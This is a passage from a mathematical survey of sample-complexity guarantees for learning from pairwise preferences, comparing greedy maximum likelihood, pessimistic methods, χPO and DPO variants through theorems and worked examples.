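The result generalises a theorem for one-hot features, where $d$ is the number of responses. For that case, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves upper and lower bounds in terms of the eigenvalues of the comparison graph's Laplacian. With general features, $d$ can overstate the difficulty. Directions that never vary within a prompt add no noise to the gradient, so the proof still works if $d$ is replaced by the number of directions that do vary in the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reduces the dimension in a similar way for learners that observe rewards directly. Its bounds for learning from reward differences use the dimension of the centred features,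 which is at most $d$ and can be smaller.

### Why a small average error can still mislead

An average over the recorded pairs gives little weight to rare kinds of pair. If only one of the $n$ pairs differs along some direction, an error of 1 in that pair's reward gap adds just $1/n$ to the average squared error, less than the $d/(\gamma^2 n)$ the bound allows. The fitted reward can therefore satisfy the bound for every $n$ and remain badly wrong in that direction. If that error makes some response look good, greedy learning will favor that response.

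Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with one prompt and four responses. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $-0.9$ |
| $y_2$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $-1$ |
| $y_3$ | $(0,0,0)$ | $0$ |
| $y_4$ | $(0,1,0)$ | $0.1$ |

The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ and a single comparison of $y_2$ with $y_3$. The best response, $y_4$, is in none of them. But $y_4$ differs from $y_3$ by $(0,1,0)$, just as $y_1$ differs from $y_2$, so the $n-1$ comparisons help to measure the advantage of $y_4$ over $y_3$. Only the single comparison of $y_2$ with $y_3$ gives information about the first weight.

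In that comparison, $y_3$ has the higher reward by 1, but $y_2$ wins with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. When $y_2$ wins, raising the first weight always makes the data more probable, up to the length limit $B=2$, so the estimated first weight is positive. Since $y_1$ has the features of $y_4$ plus $(1,0,0)$, the learner ranks $y_1$ above $y_4$, and for the same reason it ranks $y_2$ above $y_3$. It therefore chooses $y_1$ or $y_2$, both of which are worse than $y_4$ by at least 1.

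The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the expected suboptimality of greedy learning for every $n>1$. Its proof multiplies 0.26 by 0.5, the chance that $y_2$ wins more than 45% of its comparisons with $y_1$, but this step assumes $n>500$. A direct calculation raises the bound to 0.26 for every $n>1$. It uses the fact that, after an upset, the length limit can keep the first weight from being positive only if $y_1$ has won almost all of its comparisons with $y_2$, and the chance of that is never above about 2%.

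More data do not help here because every added comparison is between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The rare comparison makes up $1/n$ of the data, so the sampling distribution changes as $n$ grows. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows why this matters for one-hot features. If the distribution of pairs stays fixed and connects the responses, the maximum-likelihood rewards converge to the true ones. Suppose 1% of the comparisons in the example were between $y_2$ and $y_3$. At $n=900$ there would be about nine such comparisons, and $y_2$ would win most of them with probability 7%. At $n=2{,}500$ there would be about 25, and the probability would be below 1%.

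The 2024 paper argues that data whose coverage thins as $n$ grows imitate a high-dimensional problem, in which $n$ is comparable to $d$ and some directions appear far less often than others. Its simpler example has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The judge compares the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The third wins that comparison with probability 27%, and if it does, maximum likelihood without a length limit gives it an infinite advantage. With ten such responses, each compared once with the best, the chance of at least one upset is 96%. Greedy learning therefore has more chances to go wrong when a dataset has many rarely seen features.

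Several later results favour greedy learning when the problem stays fixed as $n$ grows. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, with data sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a fixed model class that meets two conditions, the expected suboptimality falls exponentially in $n$, the same kind of rate as Kang's. These results are compatible with the failure above because their constants depend on the class and the sampling distribution, and for any one distribution the rare comparisons become numerous once $n$ is large enough.

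### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose starts from the same fitted weights but uses them differently. The learner first forms a confidence set, which contains every permitted weight vector $\theta'$ close enough to the estimate:

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta'\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le R_n, \qquad R_n = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

By the error bound, the true weights lie in this set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The set is narrow in directions where the two options differ in many pairs, and wide in other directions.

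Next, the learner gives each policy the lowest value that any member of the set would assign to it. Values are relative to a baseline, a fixed feature vector $v$. If $\phi_\pi$ denotes the average features of policy $\pi$, as before, the score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot(\phi_\pi-v) - R_n\,\Lambda_\pi, \qquad \Lambda_\pi = \sqrt{(\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

The first term is the estimated advantage over the baseline. The second is a penalty proportional to $\Lambda_\pi$, which is large when $\pi$ differs from the baseline in directions in which the data rarely vary. Apart from $\lambda$, the square of $\Lambda_\pi$ is the measure of feature coverage from the previous section. The learner outputs the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score.

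For any comparison policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2R_n\Lambda_\pi .$$

The suboptimality is thus at most the estimation error times the coverage factor of the comparison policy alone. To see why $\hat\pi$ needs no coverage of its own, suppose that the true weights are in the confidence set. The true advantage of $\hat\pi$ over the baseline is then at least its score, which is at least the score of $\pi$ because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. So $\hat\pi$ can be worse than $\pi$ only by the amount by which the true advantage of $\pi$ exceeds its score, which is at most $2R_n\Lambda_\pi$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents this as a general property of lower confidence bounds, where the guarantee depends only on how much the learner underestimates the policy it wants to match.

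In the four-response example, take $v=(0,0,0)$, the features of $y_3$. Then $\Lambda$ is about 1 for $y_4$ and about $\sqrt n$ for $y_1$ and $y_2$. Since $R_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty on $y_4$ vanishes as $n$ grows, while the penalties on $y_1$ and $y_2$ stay large. The learner picks $y_3$, losing 0.1, until the data show clearly that $y_4$ is better. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example 100 times at each of several values of $n$ between 10 and 500. The error in the maximum likelihood weights, measured by $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$, fell as $n$ grew, but the greedy policy did not become good. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell towards zero.

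### Why the baseline matters

Earlier pessimistic methods for offline reinforcement learning observed rewards directly and had no baseline. Zhu and colleagues show why a baseline $v$ is needed when the data are comparisons, using two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The only feature difference is $(0,1)$, so the data contain no information about the reward weight on the first coordinate. With $v=(0,0)$, the first response has $\Lambda\approx 1/\sqrt\lambda$, which is 10 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 100 for $\lambda=0.0001$. This apparent uncertainty does not affect the choice between the responses, since both have the same first coordinate. With $v=(1,0)$, that coordinate cancels and $\Lambda$ is at most 1.

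Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector $v$ from all features leaves the induced policy unchanged. This is true of greedy learning, but changing $v$ can change a pessimistic learner's choice because $v$ enters the penalty.

Their own four-response example shows how much the choice of $v$ can matter. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to $y_2$, since $y_2$ appears in every pair. The data give a precise estimate of $y_1$'s value relative to $y_2$, but the estimates for $y_3$ and $y_4$ depend on the single comparison. With a confidence set as wide as the theorem requires, the learner now avoids $y_3$ and $y_4$, chooses $y_1$ or $y_2$, and loses at least 1. Greedy learning does better, because it picks $y_3$ or $y_4$ about 73% of the time.

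This is consistent with the theorem, because with the new baseline $\Lambda$ for $y_4$ is about $\sqrt n$ and the bound no longer shrinks. One comparison cannot reliably show whether $y_1$ and $y_2$ are better or worse than $y_3$ and $y_4$, so the baseline determines which side the learner favours by default. In the proof, that default happens to be correct. The three-response example from 2024 is a clearer case for pessimism, because its best response appears in every pair and taking either of the two well-compared responses as the baseline leads the learner to avoid the third.

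### What dimension and coverage each cost

Could a cleverer method need less data? Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every learner. Consider all problems in which the best policy has $\Lambda_{\pi^\star}\le\Lambda$, with $v=0$ and an invertible $\Sigma$; here $\pi^\star$ is the policy with the highest plain reward. If $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge 2$ and $n\ge C d\Lambda^2$, then for some choice of features every method has suboptimality of at least

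$$C\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

on at least one of these problems. The two constants written $C$ need not be equal.

The hard problems have $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, most comparisons are between the first and second responses, and a share of only $2/\Lambda^2$ are between the first and third. The third response is slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently for each prompt, so the learner must determine which is better separately for each prompt. The third response appears in about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons per prompt, which is too few to detect a reward difference much smaller than $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

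Suppose $\Lambda=2$, $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is $2\times\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.2$. In the hard problems, the third response has about 150 comparisons per prompt, which gives its reward a standard error of about 0.16. The proof as written keeps the reward differences below $1/(6d)$ so that the weight vector has length at most 1. For $d=100$ and $\Lambda=2$, this would take 48 million comparisons. At $n=10{,}000$, the same construction needs a weight vector of length about 2.6.

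The upper bound depends on $n$, $d$ and $\Lambda$ in the same way but has an extra factor of $1/\gamma$. With $LB=1$ and the appendix's value of $\gamma$, it is about 1.9 for the same figures, and no two rewards can differ by more than 2. For a suboptimality of 0.1, the lower-bound formula gives 40,000 comparisons and the upper-bound formula 3.6 million, again ignoring constants. Zhu and colleagues call the method optimal up to constant factors. This is fair if $LB$ is small and fixed, but their two theorems do not establish how the best possible error grows with the size of the rewards. Kim and colleagues have since proved another lower bound in terms of coverage and dimension. It applies to every method that uses only pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, including DPO.

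The dimension is the number of quantities the learner has to estimate, and doubling it doubles the comparisons needed for a given accuracy. Coverage determines how much the errors in those estimates grow when the learner uses them to value a particular policy, and doubling $\Lambda$ quadruples the comparisons. If a policy differs from the baseline by one unit in a direction in which only 1% of pairs differ, also by one unit, then $\Lambda$ is about 10, whatever the dimension. With $d=100$, bringing the lower-bound formula back to 0.2 would then take 250,000 comparisons.

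In practice, $\Lambda$ and $d$ often rise together. If the feature differences in the data have length 1 and are spread evenly over $d$ directions, each direction has $1/d$ of the total variation, and a policy one unit away from the baseline has $\Lambda=\sqrt d$. The formula $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ then becomes $d/\sqrt n$, which is 1 in the example. Taking $\Lambda=2$ with $d=100$ therefore assumes that the data vary more in the relevant direction than in a typical one, or that averaging over prompts has brought the policy's features close to the baseline's.

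Some developers collect rankings of $K$ responses, and each ranking implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise results. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on these as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound of the same form for this approach, but $n$ in it counts rankings, so the implied pairs improve the bound only through the directions they add to $\Sigma$. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient when $n$ is large. In simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, it gave smaller errors than splitting the rankings into pairs, and the difference was larger for nine.

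### When training also changes the features

All these bounds keep $\phi$ fixed, so they apply to training only the last layer of a reward model. Later theory, including *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, still makes this assumption. Models of about seven billion parameters commonly have a width of 4,096 features. With that many features and the 150,000 pairs used for Instella-MoE, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.17, so the bound might be informative if $\Lambda$ and $1/\gamma$ were small.

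If training also changes $\phi$, as it could for InstructGPT, the matrix $\Sigma$ computed from the original features no longer describes what the data cover. A response with unusual features before training may have features similar to those of many other responses afterward, or the reverse. A confidence set based on the original features is therefore not guaranteed to contain the true reward.

Zhu and colleagues extend the error bound to a reward that depends smoothly but nonlinearly on its parameters. The feature vector becomes the gradient of the reward at the true parameters, which the learner doesn't know, and the bound gains a term proportional to the curvature of the reward function. They leave open how to remove this term, which does not shrink as $n$ grows, and how to obtain confidence bounds for slowly changing features. For neural networks, they suggest approximations such as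 the KL penalty that InstructGPT already used. That penalty discourages responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely produces, even when their features are well covered, so it is at best a rough substitute for $R_n\Lambda_\pi$.

In the nonlinear bound, $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. For a reward model with seven billion parameters trained on 150,000 comparisons, $d/n$ exceeds 46,000, so the bound gives no information. A useful guarantee for such a model has to measure the size of the reward class by something other than parameter count.

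## Competing with every covered policy when the reward is not linear

For networks whose features change during training, the theory replaces the feature dimension $d$ with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards or policies. It also replaces the matrix $\Sigma$ with more general measures of how wrong a fitted reward could be about a given policy.

### Counting candidates instead of features

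Suppose the learner has a finite set $\mathcal R$ of candidate rewards that includes the true one. A candidate with the wrong win rates will usually make the recorded choices less probable than the true reward does, and the chance that it doesn't falls exponentially as $n$ grows. The chance that at least one such candidate fits the choices as well as the true reward is at most $|\mathcal R|$ times larger. A number of extra comparisons proportional to $\log|\mathcal R|$ offsets that factor. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.7.

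For an infinite class, the proofs use the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. With linear rewards, its logarithm is roughly $d\log n$, which gives the linear result with an extra logarithmic factor.

For very large models, counting the possible weights still gives a bound as uninformative as the earlier one for nonlinear rewards, because the logarithm of that count is proportional to the number of parameters. The theorems below apply to any policy class, but they are useful only if the class contains far fewer meaningfully different policies than its parameter count suggests.

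### Planning against the least favourable reward

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended pessimism to general reward classes. Their learner first finds the reward in $\mathcal R$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. It then keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the best, where $\zeta$ is proportional to $\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$. Call the resulting confidence set $\mathcal R_n$. The learner outputs the policy with the best worst case:

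$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{r\in\mathcal R_n}\Big\{\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb E_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y')]\Big\}.$$

The subtracted term is a baseline, and it does the same job as the vector $v$ in the linear method.

Their coverage coefficient asks how badly a reward could misjudge the comparison policy $\pi$ while predicting the data well. Write $\Delta_r(y,y')$ for the amount by which $r$ underestimates the true reward gap between $y$ and $y'$. When $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ supplies both the pairs and the baseline, the coefficient is

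$$C_{\mathcal R}(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy then satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; c\,\kappa\, C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every $\pi$, where $c$ is a constant. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the factor $\kappa = 2+e^{R_{\max}}+e^{-R_{\max}}$ again comes from the flattest part of the logistic curve. If the comparison policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself, the coefficient is zero, so the learned policy is very probably no worse than the model that wrote the data.

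The coefficient depends on which rewards are in $\mathcal R$. For linear rewards it never exceeds the coverage factor $\Lambda_\pi$, apart from the details of how one averages over the data, so it can be finite even when $\pi$ favours a response that appears in no pair. If $\mathcal R$ instead contains every function, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2=(C^\pi-1)/2$, where $C^\pi$ is the average density ratio. In the example with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2$ is 0.5 for the policy that always gives the first response and 49.5 for the one that always gives the third.

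$\hat\pi$ is hard to compute. When rewards are linear, a formula gives each policy's lowest plausible value. For a neural network, the confidence set contains every setting of the weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and these settings cannot be listed. The least favourable setting also changes with the policy, so the learner has to search again after each update. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general. As a practical substitute, they suggest replacing the strict limit on $\mathcal R_n$ with a penalty on rewards that fit the data poorly.

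### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues avoid the search by building the pessimism into the penalty. Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation or χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with the function $\phi(z)=z+\log z$. ($\phi$ here has nothing to do with the feature vector.) Writing $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the density ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the winner and the loser, the loss is

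$$-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big),$$

where the clip cuts off values below $-2R_{\max}$ or above $2R_{\max}$. True reward gaps never reach these limits, so the clip only removes the incentive to push the ratios of compared responses to extremes.

The new function comes from a new penalty. The $\chi^2$-divergence between a policy and the reference policy is

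$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

χPO starts from the objective $J(\pi)-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two penalties together equal $\beta$ times the average of $f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $z$ is the density ratio. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so $r^*(x,y)-\beta f'(z)$ must be the same for every response to a prompt. The derivative is $f'(z)=(z-1)+(\log z+1)=z+\log z$. Hence

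$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+Z(x),$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimal policy for this objective and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses.

The KL term makes this formula valid. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta=0.1$. With the $\chi^2$ penalty alone, the formula would require density ratios that differ by 10 and average 1, so the worse response would need a ratio of $-4$. The formula fails because the real optimum gives that response probability zero. The KL term's logarithm prevents this because it falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee when the weight on the KL term is any positive fraction of $\beta$.

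### Why this penalty amounts to pessimism

Expanding the square in the definition of the divergence gives

$$2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]-2+1=C^\pi-1,$$

because averaging the squared ratio over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same as averaging the ratio over $\pi$. So $C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}$, and penalising the divergence means penalising poor coverage directly. The divergence also equals the square of Zhan and colleagues' coefficient when $\mathcal R$ contains every function.

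Suppose that a fitted reward has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on gaps between responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As before, its error in valuing a policy $\pi$ relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon\;\le\;\beta C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

Subtracting $\beta C^\pi$ from the estimated value therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, up to a term $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$ that is the same for every policy. A KL penalty grows too slowly to do this. For example, if a policy always gives one response, and the reference probability of that response falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the possible error $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$ grows a hundredfold while the KL divergence only triples, from 4.6 to 13.8.

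χPO never explicitly optimises a policy against a reward, so the proof needs one more fact. Training produces a policy $\hat\pi$, which defines the implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Huang and colleagues prove that $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for this implicit reward under the mixed penalty. Its penalised score is then at least that of any comparison policy $\pi$. Up to constants, this gives

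$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon+\beta C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The coverage of $\hat\pi$ has disappeared, because the penalty on $\hat\pi$ offsets the error in valuing it. A large $\beta$ makes the learner too cautious about $\pi$, while a small one lets it exploit errors in $\hat r$. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^\pi}$ balances the two, and with the statistical error filled in the result is

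$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can produce, $V_{\max}$ the largest implicit reward gap under any of them, and $\varepsilon$ now the target accuracy. To come within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$, the learner needs on the order of $V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}C^\pi\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

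### How far each penalty lets a policy move

Under the mixed penalty, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. For $\beta=0.01$, they are 101 and about $10^{43}$.

In the example with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 0 and 1, setting $\beta=0.1$ gives the third response 99.6% of the probability under KL but less than 9% under the mixed penalty. If the estimated rewards are right, the mixed penalty therefore yields a much lower expected reward at this $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, it gives the third response 93%. Because the same $\beta$ can produce such different policies, a fair comparison has to use the best $\beta$ for each method.

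Huang and colleagues study a case where the data may not show which response is best. For a single prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a poor response otherwise. The safe response has reward $\tfrac12$ and the poor one 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. When $n$ is large, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any of the $n$ pairs. Both candidate rewards then fit the data equally well, and we can suppose the learner picks the wrong one.

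No learner could match the good rare response here, but it should still do about as well as the safe response, for which $C^\pi=2$. With $n=1{,}000$, DPO with $\beta=0.05$ gives the bad rare response 96% of the probability and loses 0.48 relative to the safe one. χPO with $\beta=1/\sqrt n\approx0.03$ gives that response less than 1% and loses about 0.004. Raising $\beta$ to around 0.15 reduces DPO's loss to about 0.03, so this example alone doesn't show that every value of $\beta$ is bad for DPO. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to show that.

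If every implicit reward gap in $\Pi$ is at most $V_{\max}$, then no density ratio can be much larger than $V_{\max}/\beta$. This is a form of global coverage, so one objection to the guarantee is that it assumes its conclusion. But combining this bound with a guarantee for greedy learning gives an error of order $\sqrt{1/(\beta n)}$ plus a bias of order $\beta$, and even with the best choice of $\beta$ their sum shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$. The proof for χPO achieves $n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring the other factors, an accuracy of 0.01 then takes about ten thousand comparisons instead of about a million.

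### Constants, tuning and coverage

Those other factors can be large. One useful comparison policy draws 100 responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and returns the one with the highest true reward. It can't raise any response's probability more than a hundredfold, so $C^\pi\le100$. With a million candidate policies and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $C^\pi\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ is at most about 138,000. If $R_{\max}=1$ and $V_{\max}=2$, the other factors multiply this by about 220, to about 30 million. If $R_{\max}=3$ and $V_{\max}=6$, they multiply it by almost 6 million.

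At least part of the exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$ seems to come from the analysis, although Huang and colleagues describe it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The clip allows gaps of up to $2R_{\max}$, and the proof, like the one for linear rewards, treats every pair as if its gap were that large. $V_{\max}$ is easier to control, because removing policies with implausibly large implicit gaps reduces it to $2R_{\max}$ without removing the optimal policy.

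The best $\beta$ depends on $C^\pi$, which the developer usually doesn't know. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ doesn't require $C^\pi$ and still gives a guarantee for every comparison policy at once, but the error bound then grows with $C^\pi$ instead of $\sqrt{C^\pi}$. When $C^\pi=100$, this raises the required number of comparisons by a factor of 100. If a class of bounded rewards generates the policies, some single $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparison policies, but Huang and colleagues don't know how to find it from the data.

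The theorem also requires $\Pi$ to contain $\pi^*_\beta$, the exact optimum for the mixed penalty. This policy changes with $\beta$, so a class that contains the optimum for one value of $\beta$ may not contain it for another.

χPO also gives up some of what features offer. Its guarantee uses density ratios, and Huang and colleagues say that coverage measures reflecting the structure of the reward class appear to be out of reach for their techniques. The guarantee therefore says nothing about competing with a response that never appears in the data, even if its features are well covered.

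### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

In 2024, Liu and colleagues, Cen and colleagues, and Fisch and colleagues proposed another way to make DPO pessimistic. They add a supervised loss that rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses probable. The method minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\;-\;\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)],$$

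with the DPO loss averaged over the data and $\alpha\ge0$ setting the weight of the supervised term.

The idea comes from a game between a policy and a reward. The policy maximises, and the reward minimises, the sum of the reward model's loss and $\alpha$ times the policy's KL-regularised advantage over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the policy moves first, it must do well against every reward that fits the data, and this version does achieve a guarantee under single-policy coverage for general classes. If the reward moves first, the policy's best reply is the exponential formula from DPO's derivation. Substituting it turns the policy's advantage into $-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta]$ plus a constant, which gives the supervised loss.

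The two orders of play have the same value when the reward class is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidate rewards is also a candidate. Linear rewards have this property, but neural networks generally don't, because averaging two networks' outputs may require a larger network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, restate Liu and colleagues' guarantee as an error of order $e^{2R_{\max}}C^\pi/\sqrt n$ in the KL-regularised objective. This has the same dependence on coverage and $n$ as χPO without tuning.

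The example with two rare responses shows how the order matters. Its class contains only two rewards, and not their average. If the policy is chosen first, either rare response could be worthless, so the learner favours the safe response, which has reward $\tfrac12$ under both rewards. If the reward is chosen first, the two candidates have equal value and the learner may choose the wrong one. The supervised term cannot break the tie, because the policies for the two rewards give the reference model's responses the same average log-probability.

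Huang and colleagues rule out every choice of $\beta$ by adding a second, equally common prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the others. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to benefit from this difference, and a small $\beta$ causes the earlier failure on the other prompt. They prove that, with at least a fixed probability, the loss relative to always giving the safe response is at least a constant if $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$, and at least a constant divided by $\log n$ otherwise. This holds for every $\alpha\ge0$, including plain DPO at $\alpha=0$.

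The failure is about rates, and at realistic sample sizes it may be small. If the advantage on the second prompt is $1/(2\log n)$, the lower bound for large $\beta$ works out at about $0.067/\log n$, or 0.01 at $n=1{,}000$. It would take more than $10^{29}$ comparisons to bring this below 0.001, whereas χPO's error falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The proof also lets the tie between the two rewards go the wrong way. It shows that the supervised loss gives no general guarantee for non-convex classes, but the loss may still help on ordinary data. (χPO itself beat plain DPO in a small summarisation experiment.)

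### Judges whose preferences no reward explains

All these guarantees use the Bradley–Terry model, which connects comparisons through a reward function. Without one, the definition of a good policy has to change. Huang and colleagues use the minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. They measure how far a policy falls short of this by its duality gap, which is twice the largest margin (win rate minus loss rate) that any rival achieves against it.

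They prove that single-policy coverage is no longer enough. There are two problems that differ only in the judge's preferences, and in both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers a minimax winner with a density ratio of at most 2. For every $n$ and every algorithm, the expected duality gap is at least $1/8$ on one of the two problems, even if the learner knows the two possible judges.

Suppose, for example, that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes A and B equally often and never writes C, and that two possible judges are both indifferent between A and B. Judge 1 always prefers C to B, but prefers A to C 75% of the time. Judge 2 has the same preferences with A and B swapped. The minimax winner is A for Judge 1 and B for Judge 2, and both are well covered. But the data contain only comparisons between A and B, which each response wins half the time, so they look the same for both judges. The best hedge is to write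 each response a third of the time, but under either judge some rival policy still beats it 58% of the time.

If preferences came from a reward function, a judge's indifference between A and B would mean that they had equal rewards, so they would do equally well against C. The learner could then choose either without knowing anything about C. With general preferences, whether A is a good choice depends on how it does against responses that the data may not contain.

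Huang and colleagues also give a version of χPO for general preferences. It fits a model of the judge to the $n$ comparisons and then improves the policy over several rounds. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated winning margin against the current policy, and the algorithm updates the policy towards higher reward under the mixed penalty. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

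This version needs what the paper calls local coverage. For every policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ must cover well some response strategy that is nearly the best against that policy. The condition is stronger than single-policy coverage but doesn't require $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to cover every policy. It fails in the example because C is the only response that Judge 1 prefers to B, and the data contain no C.

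### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Sometimes the judge compares two sequences of actions, such as two attempts by an agent to complete a task in $H$ steps. One natural measure of coverage is how many times more often, at each step, the target policy reaches a state and takes a given action there than the data do. This ratio can be far smaller than the density ratio of complete sequences. Zhan and colleagues give problems where the per-step ratio is $C$ and the ratio for the sequence is $C^H$. With $C=2$ and $H=20$, the two ratios are 2 and about a million.

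They also prove that per-step coverage isn't enough in general, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Suppose there are two steps, each with actions $a$ and $b$, and the data contain only the sequences $aa$ and $bb$, equally often. The per-step ratio of $ab$ is 2, since each of its actions appears in half the data at the right step. But if $aa$ and $bb$ tie, the best sequence might be $ab$ with reward 2 while $ba$ has reward 0, or the other way round. No number of comparisons between $aa$ and $bb$ can distinguish these two cases.

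A more favourable result comes from Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. They assume that a single Markov policy, one whose choice at each step depends only on the current state, generates both sequences in every pair. This excludes the example above, where the second action copies the first. Their algorithm fits a separate reward for each step by logistic regression on the comparisons, and evaluates each policy pessimistically. With step rewards between 0 and 1, and classes rich enough for the rewards and value functions it has to estimate, its suboptimality is of order

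$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}},$$

where $C_{sa}$ is the per-step coverage of the best policy. The bound also has factors that depend on the preference model. Ren and Xie treat them as fixed, but longer sequences can have larger gaps in total reward, where the judge's choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

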